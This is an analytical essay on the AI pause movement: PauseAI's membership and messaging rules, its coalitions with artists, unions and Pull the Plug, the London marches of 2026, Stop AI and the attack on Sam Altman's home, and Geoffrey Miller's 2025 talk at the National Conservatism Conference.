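Asked whether its members are just afraid of new technology, PauseAI describes most of them as techno-optimists. It says many work in AI development or love gadgets, and that they found it painful to conclude that a technology they had looked forward to might destroy humanity. Yudkowsky told the same story about himself in *Raised in Technophilia*.

There seems to be no published survey of members that would test the claim. Several organisers fit the description. Fournes worked in deep learning for about ten years, and Petillo was a semiconductor engineer and video game programmer who had read Yudkowsky long before ChatGPT. But organisers are often not typical of the members. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join there are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. These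 people may still like technology, but the estimate suggests that disappointed enthusiasm for AI is only one of the common reasons for joining.

PauseAI accepts this mixture in its written rules. Its list of values includes "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires", meaning that members may worry about extinction, cyberattacks or democracy, provided they all want a pause. In its growth strategy, PauseAI tells volunteers to let people join even if their opinions differ, and to build alliances with groups it does not fully agree with. Members are supposed to leave their other politics aside so that AI safety does not become a cause of the left or the right.

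Another value is headed "Using AI is ok". PauseAI translates its website with AI and wants to avoid "purity spirals", in which members compete to reject AI more completely than one another. Many artists would find this rule hard to accept. Members may still draft a leaflet with a chatbot, but PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* forbids volunteers to publish AI-generated images or videos, probably as a concession to such people. The stated reason is that opponents could easily call the group hypocritical, even though it is not against AI.

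The same document lists unions among the audiences PauseAI wants to reach, because they are well organised and their members' jobs are at risk. It lists "AI geeks" among the people not worth much effort, since they have probably heard the arguments already. PauseAI was started by AI enthusiasts but now looks for recruits mostly outside that group.

PauseAI's membership is open, but its rules on messaging are fairly strict. Every national chapter must adopt its *Core Positions*, a list of ten claims that any spokesperson should be able to explain. One is that bias, disinformation and lost jobs are real problems that fast progress makes worse, but that dealing only with these would be a fundamental error. Others are that superintelligence is likely within a decade and that nobody is likely to solve alignment in that time. An illustrator can join without believing any of this, but has to defend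 claims about superintelligence when speaking for a chapter. Habryka feared that safety researchers would absorb their allies' beliefs, whereas PauseAI's rules put more of the pressure to adopt new beliefs on the allies.

The *Communication Strategy* also forbids rumours and "tactical self-censorship", meaning that members should not hide how worried they are in order to seem respectable. These rules make it difficult for PauseAI to pass on a complaint about AI that its own researchers think is false, although they do not require anyone to correct an ally who makes it. PauseAI does not always follow this strategy. In 2026 an AI safety researcher who supports the group complained that its British campaigns to members of Parliament hardly mentioned extinction.

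### Elmore's coalition

Elmore describes PauseAI US as a coalition of people who want to pause frontier AI for any reason. She fears extinction most, and also worries that AI systems might be able to suffer. The coalition's other members have included artists, actors from SAG-AFTRA, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, and diplomats who fear that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Elmore argues that a pause serves all of them because nobody knows what the next models will do. On this view, the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety is unnecessary, since both sides would benefit if companies stopped building more powerful systems.

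The argument is right that these worries do not conflict, at least while everyone asks for the same halt. But the halt would help some members much more than others.

| Members | Main worry | What a halt to frontier training would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety supporters | Human extinction | Exactly what they are asking for |
| Artists | Copying of their work and loss of income | Very little, because image generators can be far too small to count as frontier models |
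| Actors and campaigners against deepfakes | Digital copies of real people | Little, because existing software already makes them |
| Climate activists | Energy use and emissions | Less energy for training, but companies could still build data centres to run existing models |
| Diplomats | Inequality between countries | Uncertain: the gap might stop growing, or today's leaders might keep their advantage |

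Stable Diffusion, the program that angered illustrators in 2022, had about a billion parameters, a thousandth of PauseAI's limit. For most of these members, a pause would prevent future harm without reducing present harm. An actor could therefore lose interest in a pause once Congress passed a strong law on digital replicas, even if frontier training continued.

Recruiting people with varied concerns about AI has also been harder than its advocates expected. One PauseAI organiser used to believe that people who joined for any reason would eventually come to care about extinction risk, much as people who give up meat for the environment often come to care about animals. The group persuaded the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, to share its material, but gained no members from it. Media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention.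 After about a year of reconsidering, the organiser concluded that PauseAI should put extinction risk first in everything it does. When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for breaking promises it had made at the Seoul AI summit, the signs and speeches therefore linked the broken promises to the risk of extinction.

This is weak evidence about coalitions in general, because sharing a post takes little commitment, but it fits what happened to the illustrators, who fought for their own demands and saw little reason to adopt somebody else's. Unions and civil society groups have been more willing to work with PauseAI as organisations than artists have been to join it. PauseAI UK marched in London in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against existing harms, and PauseAI endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration that year.

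Protests need a reason to happen on a particular day, so Elmore pairs the permanent demand for a pause with a topical "small ask". One of these caused trouble in February 2024, when PauseAI US protested at OpenAI's offices after the company had removed a ban on military uses from its usage policy and was working with the Pentagon. Elmore's press release mistakenly said that OpenAI had broken its charter, its founding statement of principles, which would have been much more serious. She wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread she began on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, that she spent hours correcting every copy she could find.

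Mikhail Samin, who had joined the protest, thought the corrected version still misled people. OpenAI was helping a Pentagon research agency with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing ways to prevent suicide among veterans, and its policy still prohibited using its services to develop weapons. He said many protesters did not know this. Elmore considered it an honest mistake, which she had corrected, and another reader thought many people would object to any work with the Pentagon. Samin's complaint seems fair, because "working with the Pentagon" suggests weapons to most people. The episode also shows how a campaign strongly committed to honesty can mislead without stating anything false when it uses a topical grievance mainly to draw a crowd.

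### Elmore's charge against effective altruists

Elmore has been harsher towards the movement she came from than towards allies who care little about extinction. In June 2025, in the same Quick takes thread, she accused influential effective altruists of lacking courage. She wrote that they did not want to "arrest the tech momentum" because they saw themselves as part of a technological elite. She thought they feared being called Luddites, disliked protests and preferred good relations with AI companies to opposing them publicly. She had concluded that rationalists cared more about the Singularity and settling galaxies than about protecting people.

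Gebru and Torres had made a similar accusation from outside, though Elmore does not object to technology as such. In *The "technology" bucket error* (2023), she placed herself closer to people who think it bad to interfere with technological progress than to those who distrust artificial things, but she complained that both camps treat "technology" as a single thing. She and De Simone later made the same point against accelerationists, who put superintelligence in the same category as smartphones and steam engines.

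Some of those who replied in 2025 agreed with her. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that he had struggled with courage himself there. He added that the companies had made it "cool to race forward", and that peer pressure and money affected even people who believed they were immune. Esben Kran, a technical researcher, said the policy professionals he met were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause.

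David Denkenberger, another researcher, disagreed about motives. He guessed that most effective altruists and rationalists opposed the companies' race but also opposed a pause, because they thought an early one would increase the overall risk. He cited Carl Shulman, who has long worked on AI risk. Elmore answered that Shulman had told her he meant pauses by one country or company. Denkenberger then quoted Shulman, who thought that the world would tolerate only so much pausing and that using up that tolerance before the dangerous period would be wasteful. Shulman said he might feel differently about a binding agreement among the great powers, which is what PauseAI mainly wants.

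Shulman's argument resembles Bostrom's case for a late pause, and someone with no love of technology could accept it. Elmore's charge does not refute it, but both could be true, because a person can have a respectable argument for pausing later and also find it convenient. Denkenberger asked whether anyone had seen a poll of effective altruists on a pause, and nobody in the exchange produced one. He suggested that Elmore's disagreement was with a minority of accelerationists, while she insisted that this minority held the money and the important jobs.

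Chris Leong, who had also taken part in the argument over artists, agreed that many people lacked courage but thought shouting at them achieved little without a clear plan for them to follow. Elmore's public criticism of people who work for AI companies, or mix with those who do, has since driven away some in AI safety who might otherwise have supported PauseAI US. The group is more welcoming to a climate activist with no opinion on superintelligence than to a safety researcher at Anthropic who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone.

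### Who would steer the campaign

Critics in AI safety worry more about the laws a mixed coalition would produce than about its members. One objection on the Effective Altruism Forum was that people who dislike AI for different reasons will probably agree on the wrong policies. They might restrict image generators, which have little to do with extinction. They might also pass rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow, and independent researchers who study openly available models would be hurt first.

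Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, makes a related argument in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He expects a popular movement to form around data centre moratoria or child safety and then drop extinction. He thinks AI safety's best assets are its expert credibility and vague public support for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could damage both. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group that tries to unite left and right, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will decide what the laws contain. A 2025 poll partly supports both men. Extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so a popular movement may well neglect it, and a campaign only about extinction will struggle to become popular.

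Da Rui and Fournes list the danger that a mass movement will "drift, polarise, or turn anti-AI" among the strongest objections to their work, and much of their plan is meant to prevent it. Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can withdraw, and the leaders treat it as a warning sign if supporters start describing themselves in anti-technology terms. Because people join the movement for many reasons, the main protection is the demand itself. A member who wants to ban image generators can march with PauseAI, but the march will be for a halt to frontier training.

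That protection works only while PauseAI controls the demand. In 2026 some people argued that it would soon lose control. They said its organisers were amateurs in politics, and that if the organisers persuaded millions of people that somebody must stop AI, more skilled politicians and companies would take over that support for their own purposes. Their example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to protect the public from the railways and which, in their view, ended up helping the railways suppress competition.

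They imagined the same thing happening to AI. The leading companies would form a self-regulatory body and win it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed. The companies would then block everyone else's projects and exempt their own as safety research. Telling supporters to ask for a worldwide treaty would not help, because most would not notice the difference.

The railways are a mixed example of capture. Before the First World War the commission refused price rises that they badly wanted. The case for capture is stronger for later decades, when the commission also controlled trucking and made it hard for new firms to enter the business. Capture is still a weak point in PauseAI's proposal, which includes an agency that approves training runs, because Andreessen's bootleggers also needed a licensing system to profit. A complete halt would give companies no permits to compete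 for, so capture would become more likely as the pause relaxed into case-by-case approval.

Da Rui accepted that capture was a real threat but pointed to several safeguards. She wanted policy experts to write the demand so precisely that any tampering would show, and she thought companies would struggle to win over volunteers who fear for their children's lives. A director of PauseAI Australia gave the example of a volunteer who proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI. Within minutes, a colleague with experience of climate campaigns warned that companies could set up a sham consortium, as polluters had done.

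These safeguards protect PauseAI better than they protect the law, because members can notice when a company is flattering them but won't be present when legislators amend a treaty. Another participant answered that even a captured regulator might slow the race by reducing the number of competitors. That is true if the remaining companies feel less pressure, but it would also leave them richer and harder to stop later. The person who passed the argument on still supported campaigning for a halt and took the argument as a reason to prepare.

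### Stop AI and the limit on tactics

PauseAI sets few limits on what its members may believe, but it allows only lawful protest. In 2024 Elmore removed two members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who wanted to break the law. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman. Reichstadter appears on an old list of PauseAI teams as leader of the team that helped people start local groups.

The two men founded Stop AI that year. Members blockaded OpenAI's offices, and Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. In November 2025, according to Goldman, Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. Callers told police that he had threatened to kill people at OpenAI, and the company told staff in San Francisco to stay inside. Stop AI itself issued a statement warning the AI companies. *OpenAI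 locks down San Francisco offices*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces that warning and PauseAI US's condemnation of the threat. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, by which time Stop AI said it had removed both founders.

Elmore's decision therefore looks wise in hindsight, though it did not stop the public from confusing the two groups, whose names are similar. Da Rui and Fournes now rule out alliances with anyone they expect to encourage violence or use tactics that would damage the cause. They use protests to show how many people care, and they distinguish these from the protests of radicals who build on a general dislike of AI.

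### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

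The accused had belonged to PauseAI's public forum on Discord, a chat service. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said he had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None openly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had held no role and attended no events. PauseAI banned him after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as usual, before colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

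According to Goldman, he also joined Stop AI's forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he was told that it would.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows the groups critically, told Goldman that Elmore had never advocated violence, but argued that young, anxious people who keep hearing that extinction is near can become violent without explicit encouragement. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He also noted that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

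PauseAI argued that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because the alternative is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. One attack cannot prove or disprove this. If the charges are true, the peaceful movement available to the accused did not restrain him, but he had barely taken part in it. Transformer points to the climate movement, which has warned the public of catastrophe for decades without producing many attacks on oil executives.

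The suspect had written about existential risk, and Kirchner had helped to found a group devoted to stopping superintelligence. Their reasons were closer to PauseAI's own than to those of the artists and unions it hopes to recruit, although critics of broad coalitions expect trouble to come from outsiders who dislike technology. After the attack, social media users with no visible connection to AI safety joked about it and offered to pay the suspect's bail. The suspect's screen name on PauseAI's forum was "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war in the *Dune* novels in which humanity defeats thinking machines and bans even simple computers.

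## The London march of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, a few hundred people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with the harm AI already does. People with different worries can join PauseAI, but they all support one demand. The march was a looser arrangement, in which several groups took part and each kept its own demand. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, believed it was the first joint protest by different AI activist groups.

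### Two sign-up pages and two demands

According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Pull the Plug was a few months old. Its founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor. On its website, *Let People Control AI*, the group says it objects to a handful of American companies deciding what AI will do to everyone else, and that it is not against technology or AI.

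Miller announced the march on 4 February in his Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*. He had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with, but had kept the two brands distinct so that PauseAI UK could keep talking about future AI. Each group had its own sign-up page and demand.

On its page, PauseAI called on the head of every AI company to support a pause "in principle", by promising to pause if every other company and country did so at the same time and independent auditors monitored them all. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already told a journalist that he would, so the marchers were mainly addressing OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that made the promise could keep training models until everyone else agreed to stop, but PauseAI hoped the promise would be a first step towards a treaty.

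Pull the Plug's sign-up page, *March Against The Machines*, instead asked British ministers to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and implement their decisions. The Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* defines these as broadly representative groups of about 50 to 150 people, chosen by lottery, who learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations. A third organiser, Assemble, campaigns for citizens' assemblies in general.

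Neither demand would have restricted any AI by itself. Someone who liked most technology could support PauseAI's demand without putting anything useful at risk. Pull the Plug's demand is harder to judge because nobody can know what an assembly would decide. It might, for example, ban image generators and leave frontier training alone.

The groups did not settle on one name for the march. PauseAI seems to have first advertised it as the "AI Safety March", then adopted Pull the Plug's title, "March Against the Machines", an odd choice for people who call themselves techno-optimists. PauseAI UK later listed it as the "March for AI Safety" in a review of its year.

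### Misgivings before the march

In his announcement, Miller wrote that the vast majority of people in AI safety favour broad protests in theory but hesitate when they have to work with groups that do not emphasise existential risk.

One LessWrong reader doubted that most people favoured a conflationary alliance even in theory. The members of such an alliance understand their shared demand differently, and the reader thought many people feared this would backfire, as it had to some extent with the current American administration. The reply, admittedly based on anecdotes, was that most people wanted to use the many other worries about AI as a "force multiplier" for policies that everyone involved could support.

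Another commenter was content for others to try this but would not generally endorse it. This commenter thought the main task was to give people an accurate picture. In this view, companies are trying to build something more capable than any human and hope to have AI improve itself, but nobody knows how to control the result reliably. Competition also prevents any one company or country from stopping alone. These points are hard to convey because listeners, and often even people who work at the companies, tend to imagine a better chatbot. Talking about present harms unrelated to alignment therefore mostly distracts.

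The commenter would have felt differently if a feasible policy could help substantially and needed only a large enough coalition. But the policies that would help were radical, such as banning private individuals from owning more than eight AI chips, or negotiating a pause with China. Politicians would consider these only if they understood roughly what was at stake.

Both sides could be right about different laws. PauseAI UK has since begun campaigning for a British law that would make developers liable for harm done with their AI, and is gathering organisations to support it. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction can both want such a law without having to convince each other. But a limit on private ownership of chips would inconvenience many people, and those who had marched about copyright or data centres would have little reason to accept it. The commenter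 is probably right that the laws closest to a real pause need supporters who understand superintelligence, though the nuclear freeze won votes from supporters who backed it for very different reasons.

### The dispute over citizens' assemblies

One LessWrong commenter expected binding assemblies to be a disaster because large parts of the public had been so misinformed about vaccines, genetically modified food and nuclear power. Another replied that, unlike people answering an opinion poll, an assembly's few members are paid for their time, so they can study the subject in depth and question experts. The second commenter understood that this works fairly well.

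Nuclear power offers a partial test, since briefed citizens have considered it more than once. In 2017 the South Korean government asked 471 people whether to finish two partly built reactors, and support for finishing them rose from 37 per cent to about 60 per cent after a month of study. But when committees of the British Parliament convened an assembly on climate change in 2020, only about a third of its members wanted nuclear power in the country's plan. Opponents cited cost, safety and waste. Briefing can evidently change people's minds, but it does not reliably produce support for nuclear power.

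Much also depends on who briefs an assembly's members. Pull the Plug had promised that campaigners would hold their own assembly on AI if the government refused. Another campaign, House of the People, already had some experience of running assemblies. According to its *The People's Charter*, a grassroots movement set the programme for its first sitting in July 2025, at which 85 members met for three days. The members asked for taxes on wealth, a ban on corporate lobbying and an arms embargo on Israel, demands the campaigners might have made without them. House of the People has since held a sitting on AI. This was presumably what Pull the Plug called the first major citizens' assembly on AI in Britain when it invited supporters to discuss the results in December.

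Sceptics who think that a hundred people will misjudge AI after weeks of expert evidence should worry even more about PauseAI, a mass movement whose supporters learn about AI from leaflets. Elmore and PauseAI US are relying on the public being able to understand the danger, and they would even consider a global referendum before development resumed.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) brings the two groups' demands closer together. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, thinks that slogans will not slow dangerous AI but that an assembly could, if it represents all of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would be very different from a British one, whose decisions could not bind companies in California.

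### Who came and what they said

The best estimate of the turnout is about 300, the figure PauseAI (2026) gave in its press release and Transformer reported for the peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including the discussion afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered thousands. Evans (2026), a hostile columnist, saw a group of 100 at the start, according to *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*. A PauseAI protest in London the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

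Nobody knows how many of the 300 marchers had come to call for a pause. PauseAI UK considered the two groups equally represented. A reader of its review pointed out that this meant only about 150 people were asking for a pause. Miller thought that was a bit too low, since many had come for both groups and PauseAI had more sign-ups. But another marcher, also going by sign-ups, guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one.

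Transformer's reporter found that people often mentioned the environment, especially data centres and their use of water. Three authors and illustrators of picture books came because they feared that AI was copying their work and replacing them, and one had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician suggested a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses. Several people thought AI was mostly good for frivolous things such as memes. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, said, "I'm not a luddite, but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity." He doubted that today's models were close to catastrophic but was alarmed by how fast they had improved.

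The Extinction Rebellion volunteer, a creative worker who relies on technology for her job, insisted that the placards "weren't anti-technology" and that people were asking for a pause. The speeches were about more than a pause. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. One speaker praised Merlin, an app that identifies birds by their song and an example of the narrow AI that a pause would spare. Another warned that AI would lead to more fossil fuels and more nuclear power, and Evans heard the crowd boo both.

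### A pro-technology marcher's objections

*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a first-time protester who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise "pretty bullish on AI progress". PauseAI describes this kind of supporter as typical. About half the placards seemed to be PauseAI's, and these had messages the writer agreed with, such as "if you can't steer, don't race". A third were Pull the Plug's and the rest were homemade.

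The writer objected mainly to the speeches. A complaint about monopolies made no sense to the writer, since several companies are competing to build the best AI, and the writer disliked hearing nuclear power treated as obviously bad. One speaker said Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon, when the government had just declared the company a supply chain risk for refusing. The writer also favours designer babies, and someone was handing out leaflets against them, though the organisers were not responsible for that person. The writer felt that most of the event had been a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies, with a few references to extinction.

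The writer joined in when people chanted that they wanted to pause AI because they did not want to die, kept quiet for "Pull the plug", and was angry at a chant ordering "techbros" back to the basement. Nobody made the writer say anything false, but a marcher adds to the size of the crowd whatever the speakers say, and the writer regretted possibly having lent weight to a cause that was not their own. They agreed that groups with deep disagreements should be able to ally on common interests. They might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one shared with a group they disliked. Miller had described almost exactly this hesitation.

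The two groups had separate sign-ups, demands and placards, but they shared a stage. The writer guessed that Pull the Plug and the smaller groups had chosen most of the speakers, and the speakers did more than the placards to set the tone. Evans's column in *The Spectator* compared the marchers to cavemen howling at an eclipse and named neither group, so its readers could not have learned from it that the groups had branded themselves separately.

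A full-time PauseAI volunteer, who had left AI research to do the work, accepted most of the criticism but wanted more joint protests. The volunteer argued that the march was for journalists and the general public, and that it had drawn a bigger crowd while diluting the message only slightly. The volunteer also argued that people who fear losing power to machines are already partway to worrying about extinction. PauseAI UK's members argued for days over whether to use the word "techbro", and those against using it seem to have won.

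The day ended in a church, where people sat at about a dozen tables to discuss their concerns and what to do about them. At the table of one participant who wrote an account of the day, half the people were mostly worried about extinction, and the spokesperson mentioned it first, followed by a long list of other concerns. Another table reported that everyone agreed on one point, that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. One reader of the account pointed out that protesters are not a representative sample of the population. Another thought that such discussions help people remember what they heard and encourage them to come back.

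### Two marches in the autumn

Nine months later the groups marched separately, two weeks apart, along the same route from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. PauseAI marched first, on 21 November, to demand a moratorium on advanced AI until there are verifiable safety measures and democratic controls. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people attended and that PauseAI called it its largest rally so far. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, puts the turnout in the hundreds.

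Pull the Plug kept the name March Against the Machines for its own event on 5 December, which it organised with Extinction Rebellion. Mills reports that hundreds marched for state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. Pull the Plug's sign-up form let people choose to march with a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. The reasons it listed for marching included copyright, surveillance, public services and environmental damage, but not extinction.

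There is no sign that the groups quarrelled. Pull the Plug's invitation was open to every organisation concerned about AI, and PauseAI supporters may well have gone. But the groups no longer needed each other to draw a crowd. PauseAI UK had estimated that its protests were doubling in size roughly every seven months. At that rate, the 300 marchers in February would have become about 700 in November. If the figure of 1,000 is right, PauseAI exceeded that without Pull the Plug. The joint march may have helped by getting PauseAI into newspapers. However, PauseAI UK expected progress in AI to bring in most of its new members, and by the autumn the heads of the leading companies were calling for a pause themselves.

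Some of PauseAI's message did reach its partner, Pull the Plug. In September a Pull the Plug activist interrupted a design software company's event in London. Anadolu Ajansı's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi* quotes the activist telling the panel that people were frightened to hear of a 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years. The activist immediately added that people also feared data centres were driving two thirds of the country into drought.

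## AI risk at the National Conservatism Conference, 2025

In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, argued against superintelligence at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. This was nearly six months before PauseAI UK shared a stage with left-wing campaigners in London. Miller (not to be confused with PauseAI UK's Joseph Miller) had been active for years on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and had taught college courses on effective altruism. He introduced himself at the conference as a conservative, a patriot and a parent.

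The Israeli-American philosopher Yoram Hazony organises the conference, known as NatCon, which began in 2019. JD Vance made his name partly through speeches there before he became a senator and then vice-president. In 2025 the speakers included the director of national intelligence, the White House budget director and three senators. About 1,200 people registered, though The Argument's *A tale of two ballrooms* (2025) describes main speeches to perhaps a couple of hundred people in a room for 1,000. Miller cared more about who attended than how many did. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and he thought AI safety campaigners, most of whom lean left, were ignoring many potential allies.

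### "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything"

Miller published the text a few days later in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*. Under the title "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", he wrote that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

He began with extinction, which he thought more likely than not, and compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with the whole species. But he had found many people "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction because it seems speculative or distant, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if everything went as the AI companies hope.

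He said students already use chatbots to cheat in every class, and that he had gone back to paper tests. A superintelligent tutor might teach brilliantly, he said, but its makers would choose its values, which he expected to be "leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist". He borrowed the argument against immigration, describing AIs as newcomers who would never assimilate, would multiply by the billion and would take every job. Families would then depend on welfare that AI companies might not fund for ever. He also argued that AI companions would be so attentive that no human partner could compete with them. Developers with no religion of their own, he said, were trying to build a "sand-god" out of silicon, and it would not save anyone's soul.

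Miller wanted all development of superintelligence shut down worldwide, with strict laws and treaties to enforce the ban. He also wanted a campaign to stigmatize developers as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He did not want to ban all AI, and told the audience that he advised Keeper, which makes narrow AI matchmaking software for people who want to marry and have children.

Miller answered the objection that China would go ahead if America stopped by saying that both countries were racing off the same cliff. Once they saw this, he said, they could easily agree to stop, and neither would be tempted to cheat. In the two-player game that Grace described in 2022, this is true only when disaster is quite likely. Miller's own estimate of the risk is high enough. He said that most AI safety experts put it at 20 per cent or more, but 20 per cent is too low unless governments treat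 extinction as far worse than losing the race.

The order of the talk also created a difficulty, because someone convinced mainly by the parts about cheating and artificial girlfriends objects to software that companies already sell, which a halt to superintelligence would leave on the market. Elmore's coalition has the same problem, since a pause would not stop some of what worries its members.

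### The other speakers

Tina Nguyen reported on the conference for The Verge, a technology news site, in an article that also appears as the Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025). She found that some speakers thought society could benefit from AI if it used the technology correctly and others expected "civilizational suicide", but nearly all distrusted the industry.

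She opened with Miller confronting Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the American military and immigration authorities. Sankar had just compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism, and that its people were "feminized transhumanists" who explicitly wanted mass unemployment. The last charge is overstated, because most developers who predict mass unemployment do not call it their goal, although Mechanize, the company Barnett helped to found, does aim to automate work.

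Michael Toscano, who directs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, objected to the argument that America must beat China no matter what it sacrifices, because it would be sacrificing a happier future for people's children. He also proposed working with trade unions, which he said had long experience of confronting technological change. Nguyen said this idea had once been heretical on the right. Toscano thought Trump would be among the greatest presidents if he brought unions and conservatives together.

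Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now the host of the *War Room* podcast, gave the closing remarks. He said AI might have "tremendous upsides" but compared its dangers to a bottomless pit. The crowd applauded when he said he did not want "folks on the spectrum in Silicon Valley" making decisions for Americans, a description that could also fit many AI safety researchers.

Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute spoke about transhumanism. According to The Argument, she compared technology figures to the serpent in the Garden of Eden but said conservatives should still want them in the coalition, because politics is about addition. She added that such alliances should be short-term. Hazony similarly defended Trump's alliance with "tech bros," arguing that nobody wins elections without a coalition. The national conservatives thus already had allies in the AI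 industry whom they disliked, and safety researchers who joined them would also be allies they disliked.

Conservative opposition to transhumanism is older than the debate over AI. In 2002 a majority of George W. Bush's council on bioethics, chaired by the physician and philosopher Leon Kass, recommended a ban on cloning to produce children and a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, but Congress enacted neither. Francis Fukuyama, a member of the council, later called transhumanism one of the world's most dangerous ideas. Religious conservatives also argue that engineers should not redesign human beings because God made humans in his image. Gebru and Torres draw on some of the same history, but their objection is to eugenics.

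This tradition is a more difficult ally than the artists were for people who want to pause AI because they like technology. Bovard's audience would probably strongly dislike Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to genetically engineer geniuses.

### Whether Miller meant it

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who disliked national conservatism welcomed any warning about an AI takeover, but asked whether Miller really opposed transhumanism and atheism. The reader thought that if he did not, it was "a bit disrespectful and manipulative" to talk as though he shared his audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering.

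Miller replied that he had considered himself an atheist for several decades but now called himself an agnostic, because he saw a slight chance that the universe is a computer simulation whose programmers would be much like gods. He had no objection to reproductive technology, regenerative medicine or polygenic screening, which estimates an embryo's future health and traits from its genes. He was happy for people to use genetic selection or modification to make each generation a little healthier or smarter. But he objected to replacing humanity with superintelligent machines to settle the galaxy faster, and he thought too many transhumanists had come to welcome this.

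That position is coherent, and it shows that he was sincere about the danger. It is less clear that his listeners understood him, because he attacked "transhumanist values" without saying that he accepted several things most of them would have called transhumanist. Although he is agnostic, he also called developers "apostates to our faith," claiming a faith he does not have. That phrase was the closest the talk came to a false statement, and he could have dropped it without weakening the argument.

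A reader sceptical of extinction risk also challenged Miller's claim at NatCon that the more people know about AI, the higher they put the chance of doom. The reader answered that thousands of well-informed people build AI systems for a living and evidently do not expect AI to kill them. Miller then narrowed the claim to people who know about AI risks and AI safety. The reader pointed out that these people could just as easily have studied the arguments because they were already worried. The narrower claim may be true, but it is much less impressive.

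### The dispute on LessWrong

Excerpts from the Verge article reached LessWrong before Miller had published his text, and many of the replies were hostile. Some readers who later saw the full talk were upset by the word "Rationalists", which refers to the community around LessWrong that did much of the early thinking about AI risk. Miller had said that faith in a superintelligent saviour was the "common denominator" among technology workers, investors, "Rationalists" and others.

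One member asked Miller why he had included rationalists, since Yudkowsky, the community's founder, wants to stop superintelligence. Miller said that he considered himself a rationalist in many ways and meant only that the groups overlap. Many rationalists had fought the good fight, he wrote, but many others had gone to work for AI companies or had come to see humanity as disposable. His critic suspected a political motive, perhaps to protect himself from conservatives who might object to his ties to rationalists, and thought the remark would make it harder to bring the two communities together. Miller's defence is weak, because a common denominator is something that every member of a group shares. He had insulted one side of the alliance he was trying to build against superintelligence in order to please the other.

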